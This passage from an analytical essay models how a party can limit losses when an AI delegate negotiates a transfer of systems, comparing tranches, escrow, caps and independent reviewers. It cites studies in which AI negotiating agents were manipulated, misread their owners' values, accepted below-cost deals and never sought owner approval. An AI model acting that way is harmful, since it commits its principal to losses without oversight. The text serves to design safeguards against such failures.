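Reviewers will miss even a detectable flaw if they all fall for the same manipulation as the delegate, or work from the same mistaken account of what A values. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) shows how little a delegate may know about its principal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their tastes. Each employee also ranked ten books. The agent agreed with its owner about which of any two of those books was better 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A reviewer that checked the swaps against the same information would probably have approved them.

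A reviewer can catch such an error only by going back to the principal. A could ask some of its members to rank possible settlements without seeing the delegate's brief, then compare their rankings with the delegate's. Forethought suggests a related test, in which parties must show a real understanding of the stakes before signing an early deal. It acknowledges that people would disagree about how strict the test should be.

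Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgment during the negotiation. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit verification for weaker models, which calculates each side's profit from the final contract and rejects any deal that loses money. B's negotiator cannot affect this calculation through persuasion, but the program needs correct values. If A's delegate has supplied the figure for what B's abstention is worth, the program will approve any deal that is profitable by that figure, even if it is wrong.

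Reviewers who don't share the delegate's mistake also need the power to act on what they find. In the office market, the agents never asked their owners for approval, so even a participant who had spotted a terrible offer could not have refused it.

### The cost of stopping

A may find a flaw before the agreement is complete and still be right to continue. Suppose A can leave at any point by giving B 20 systems, and that A gets abstention worth only 0.4 of a system for each system it hands over. With 40 systems left to hand over, continuing would lose A the value of 24 systems, so it should leave. With 30 left, continuing would lose only 18, so A should complete the deal despite the flaw. A's reviewers therefore need to find the flaw within the first six tranches for leaving to be worthwhile. If A instead had to give B a fifth of the remaining systems to leave, leaving would be worthwhile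 at any stage.

The timing of B's performance matters as much as the fee. Suppose B promises permanent abstention, worth 60 systems to A, but only after it receives all 100 systems. A should never sign this. But once A has handed over 50, handing over the other 50 would get it abstention worth 60, so it should continue. A manipulative B thus has a reason to ask to perform last. A can avoid this by insisting that each tranche secure its own share of the abstention, which A keeps if the deal ends.

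A delegate may be a poor judge of when to walk away. The seller agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* were most likely to accept a price below cost when the buyer could not afford a profitable one, which is when they should have refused. One small model did so in almost 18.5 percent of those cases. Stronger models did it much less often, but A would still be wise to have someone other than the delegate decide when to stop.

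### The value of what remains

Exposure counts every system equally, but A may not value them equally. Suppose A wants a region that can survive on its own, which takes at least 50 systems. Saving 40 would then be little better than saving none. With ten tranches and a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw at each check, A would end up with too few systems in 17 percent of flawed deals. If half of all flaws were undetectable, the figure would be 58 percent.

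The order of transfer can matter even more. Suppose the best ten systems hold half the total value, the next ten hold half of what remains, and so on. If B gets the best systems first, A can expect to lose 77 percent of the value but only 32 percent of the systems under flawed terms. If B gets the least valuable systems first, A can expect to lose 7 percent of the value. A should therefore start with its least valuable systems, though B may then demand a larger share, and a party that cooperates until the last tranche and then cheats would gain much more.

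Any ranking of the systems depends on the delegate's survey, so if the survey undervalued the best systems, A might send them first by mistake. An independent valuation of all 100 before the first transfer would help prevent this.

What B does with the systems it has received also affects how much A has saved. Suppose B started with 100 systems of its own, received 50 from A, and resumed the practice in all 150 when A stopped. A would still have half its claim, but the practice could now be 50% more widespread than before the deal. Forethought mentions limits on how owners may use the resources they gain, to prevent what others regard as serious wrongs. A could attach a permanent ban on the practice to each system it transfers. B might break the ban, but the ban would not end automatically with the rest of the agreement.

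### Bargaining afresh at each stage

In the schedules so far, the delegate settles the terms once and A transfers the systems in stages. A could instead have its delegate negotiate over ten systems at a time. This limits how much A can lose from any one mistake, but gives B more chances to cause one.

Suppose B has a separate 5 percent chance of manipulating the delegate in each negotiation, and A loses every system covered by a manipulated deal. If one deal covers all 100 systems, A has a one in 20 chance of losing everything. Dividing the systems equally among ten deals reduces that chance to about one in ten trillion, but gives B a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A's expected loss is five systems in both cases.

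That tiny figure depends on the ten negotiations being independent. If the same trick either works on the delegate every time or never works, the chance of total loss is still 5 percent. One successful manipulation could also carry over into later negotiations. Cosentino and colleagues found that agreements between AI agents tended to follow the opening offers, and the price of one tranche is an obvious opening offer for the next. If a single manipulation corrupted every later stage, A's expected loss would rise from five systems to 24.

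Separate negotiations also give reviewers less time to study each set of terms. Suppose A reviews the terms before every tranche, with a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw each time. If the delegate negotiated once, A could review the same terms up to ten times, and its expected loss would be about 1.1 systems. If the delegate negotiated every tranche separately, A would review each set of terms once, and its expected loss would be 3.5 systems.

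Fresh negotiations can still be useful if A compares their results. A could use a different delegate for each tranche, each built on a different company's model and unaware of the earlier terms. If nine delegates each gave about ten systems for a year's abstention and the tenth gave ten for a month, A would know to examine the tenth agreement. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that all ten delegates had made.

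### The designs compared

This rough comparison uses the payoffs from the earlier discussion of waiting. A gains 10 units from a sound deal and loses 20 from a flawed one, in proportion to the systems released. The chance of a flaw is still 30 percent, and the yearly discount factor is still 0.9. If a flaw is detectable, each yearly review has a 30 percent chance of finding it.

The last design is Forethought's suggested 10 percent cap on early commitments. In the table, "average value" covers both sound and flawed deals.

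| Design | Expected exposure if flawed | Same, if half of flaws are undetectable | Value of a sound deal | Average value | Same, if half of flaws are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten yearly tranches | 32% | 66% | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Ten tranches, each held in escrow for two years | 16% | 58% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| All 100 held in escrow for four years, then released | 24% | 62% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
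| 10 percent cap, transferred at once | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The delay from yearly tranches reduces the value of a sound deal by about a third, but the tranches avoid enough losses to be worthwhile. Adding two years of escrow to each tranche halves exposure when every flaw is detectable, but it hardly changes the average outcome because A also waits longer for the gains from sound deals.

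Holding all 100 systems for four years does better than yearly tranches on every measure in the table. B should be almost indifferent between the two schedules, since at the same discount rate each is worth about 65 systems received today. A does better because every system gets four reviews before release. With yearly tranches, the first ten systems get none and the last ten get nine, and the extra reviews for later systems reduce exposure by less than the missing reviews for earlier ones increase it. This advantage disappears if the reviews are poor. If each review has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw, exposure is about 80 percent under either schedule.

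But a single release gives B everything at once, so A would have no systems left to withhold if B then resumed the practice. A would also have to trust the custodian with its whole claim. Yearly tranches are therefore better if A is confident in the terms but worried about B's honesty, while the single delayed release is better if A trusts B to perform but doubts its own delegate.

The cap limits A's loss even if nobody finds the flaw, but with these payoffs it is never the best choice on average. It beats yearly tranches only when flawed deals are so common that A would do better to make no deal.

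A might still want a cap because averages don't show how bad the worst outcomes are. With yearly tranches and half of all flaws undetectable, A has about a 16 percent chance of signing a flawed deal and losing all 100 systems. The cap makes losing all 100 impossible. A cap also makes sense if A distrusts its estimates of how common flaws are and how well its reviewers can find them, because the limit holds even if those estimates are badly wrong.

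Forethought suggests that the cap might apply only early on. Suppose A transferred ten systems now and the other 90 after five years of reviews, which for those 90 would amount to a long holding period. The average value would rise to 3.3. If half of all flaws were undetectable, it would rise only to 2.0, and expected exposure would be 63 percent. In either case, the limit on A's losses would end with the cap.

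A cap also has to limit the total value that all of A's delegates together can commit. If it limits only the number of systems, B will ask for the best ten, which in the earlier example hold half the total value. If it applies to each agreement separately, a delegate could give away everything by signing ten agreements with different partners. A would need to base the cap on a valuation the delegates did not supply and tell every counterparty about it before bargaining begins.
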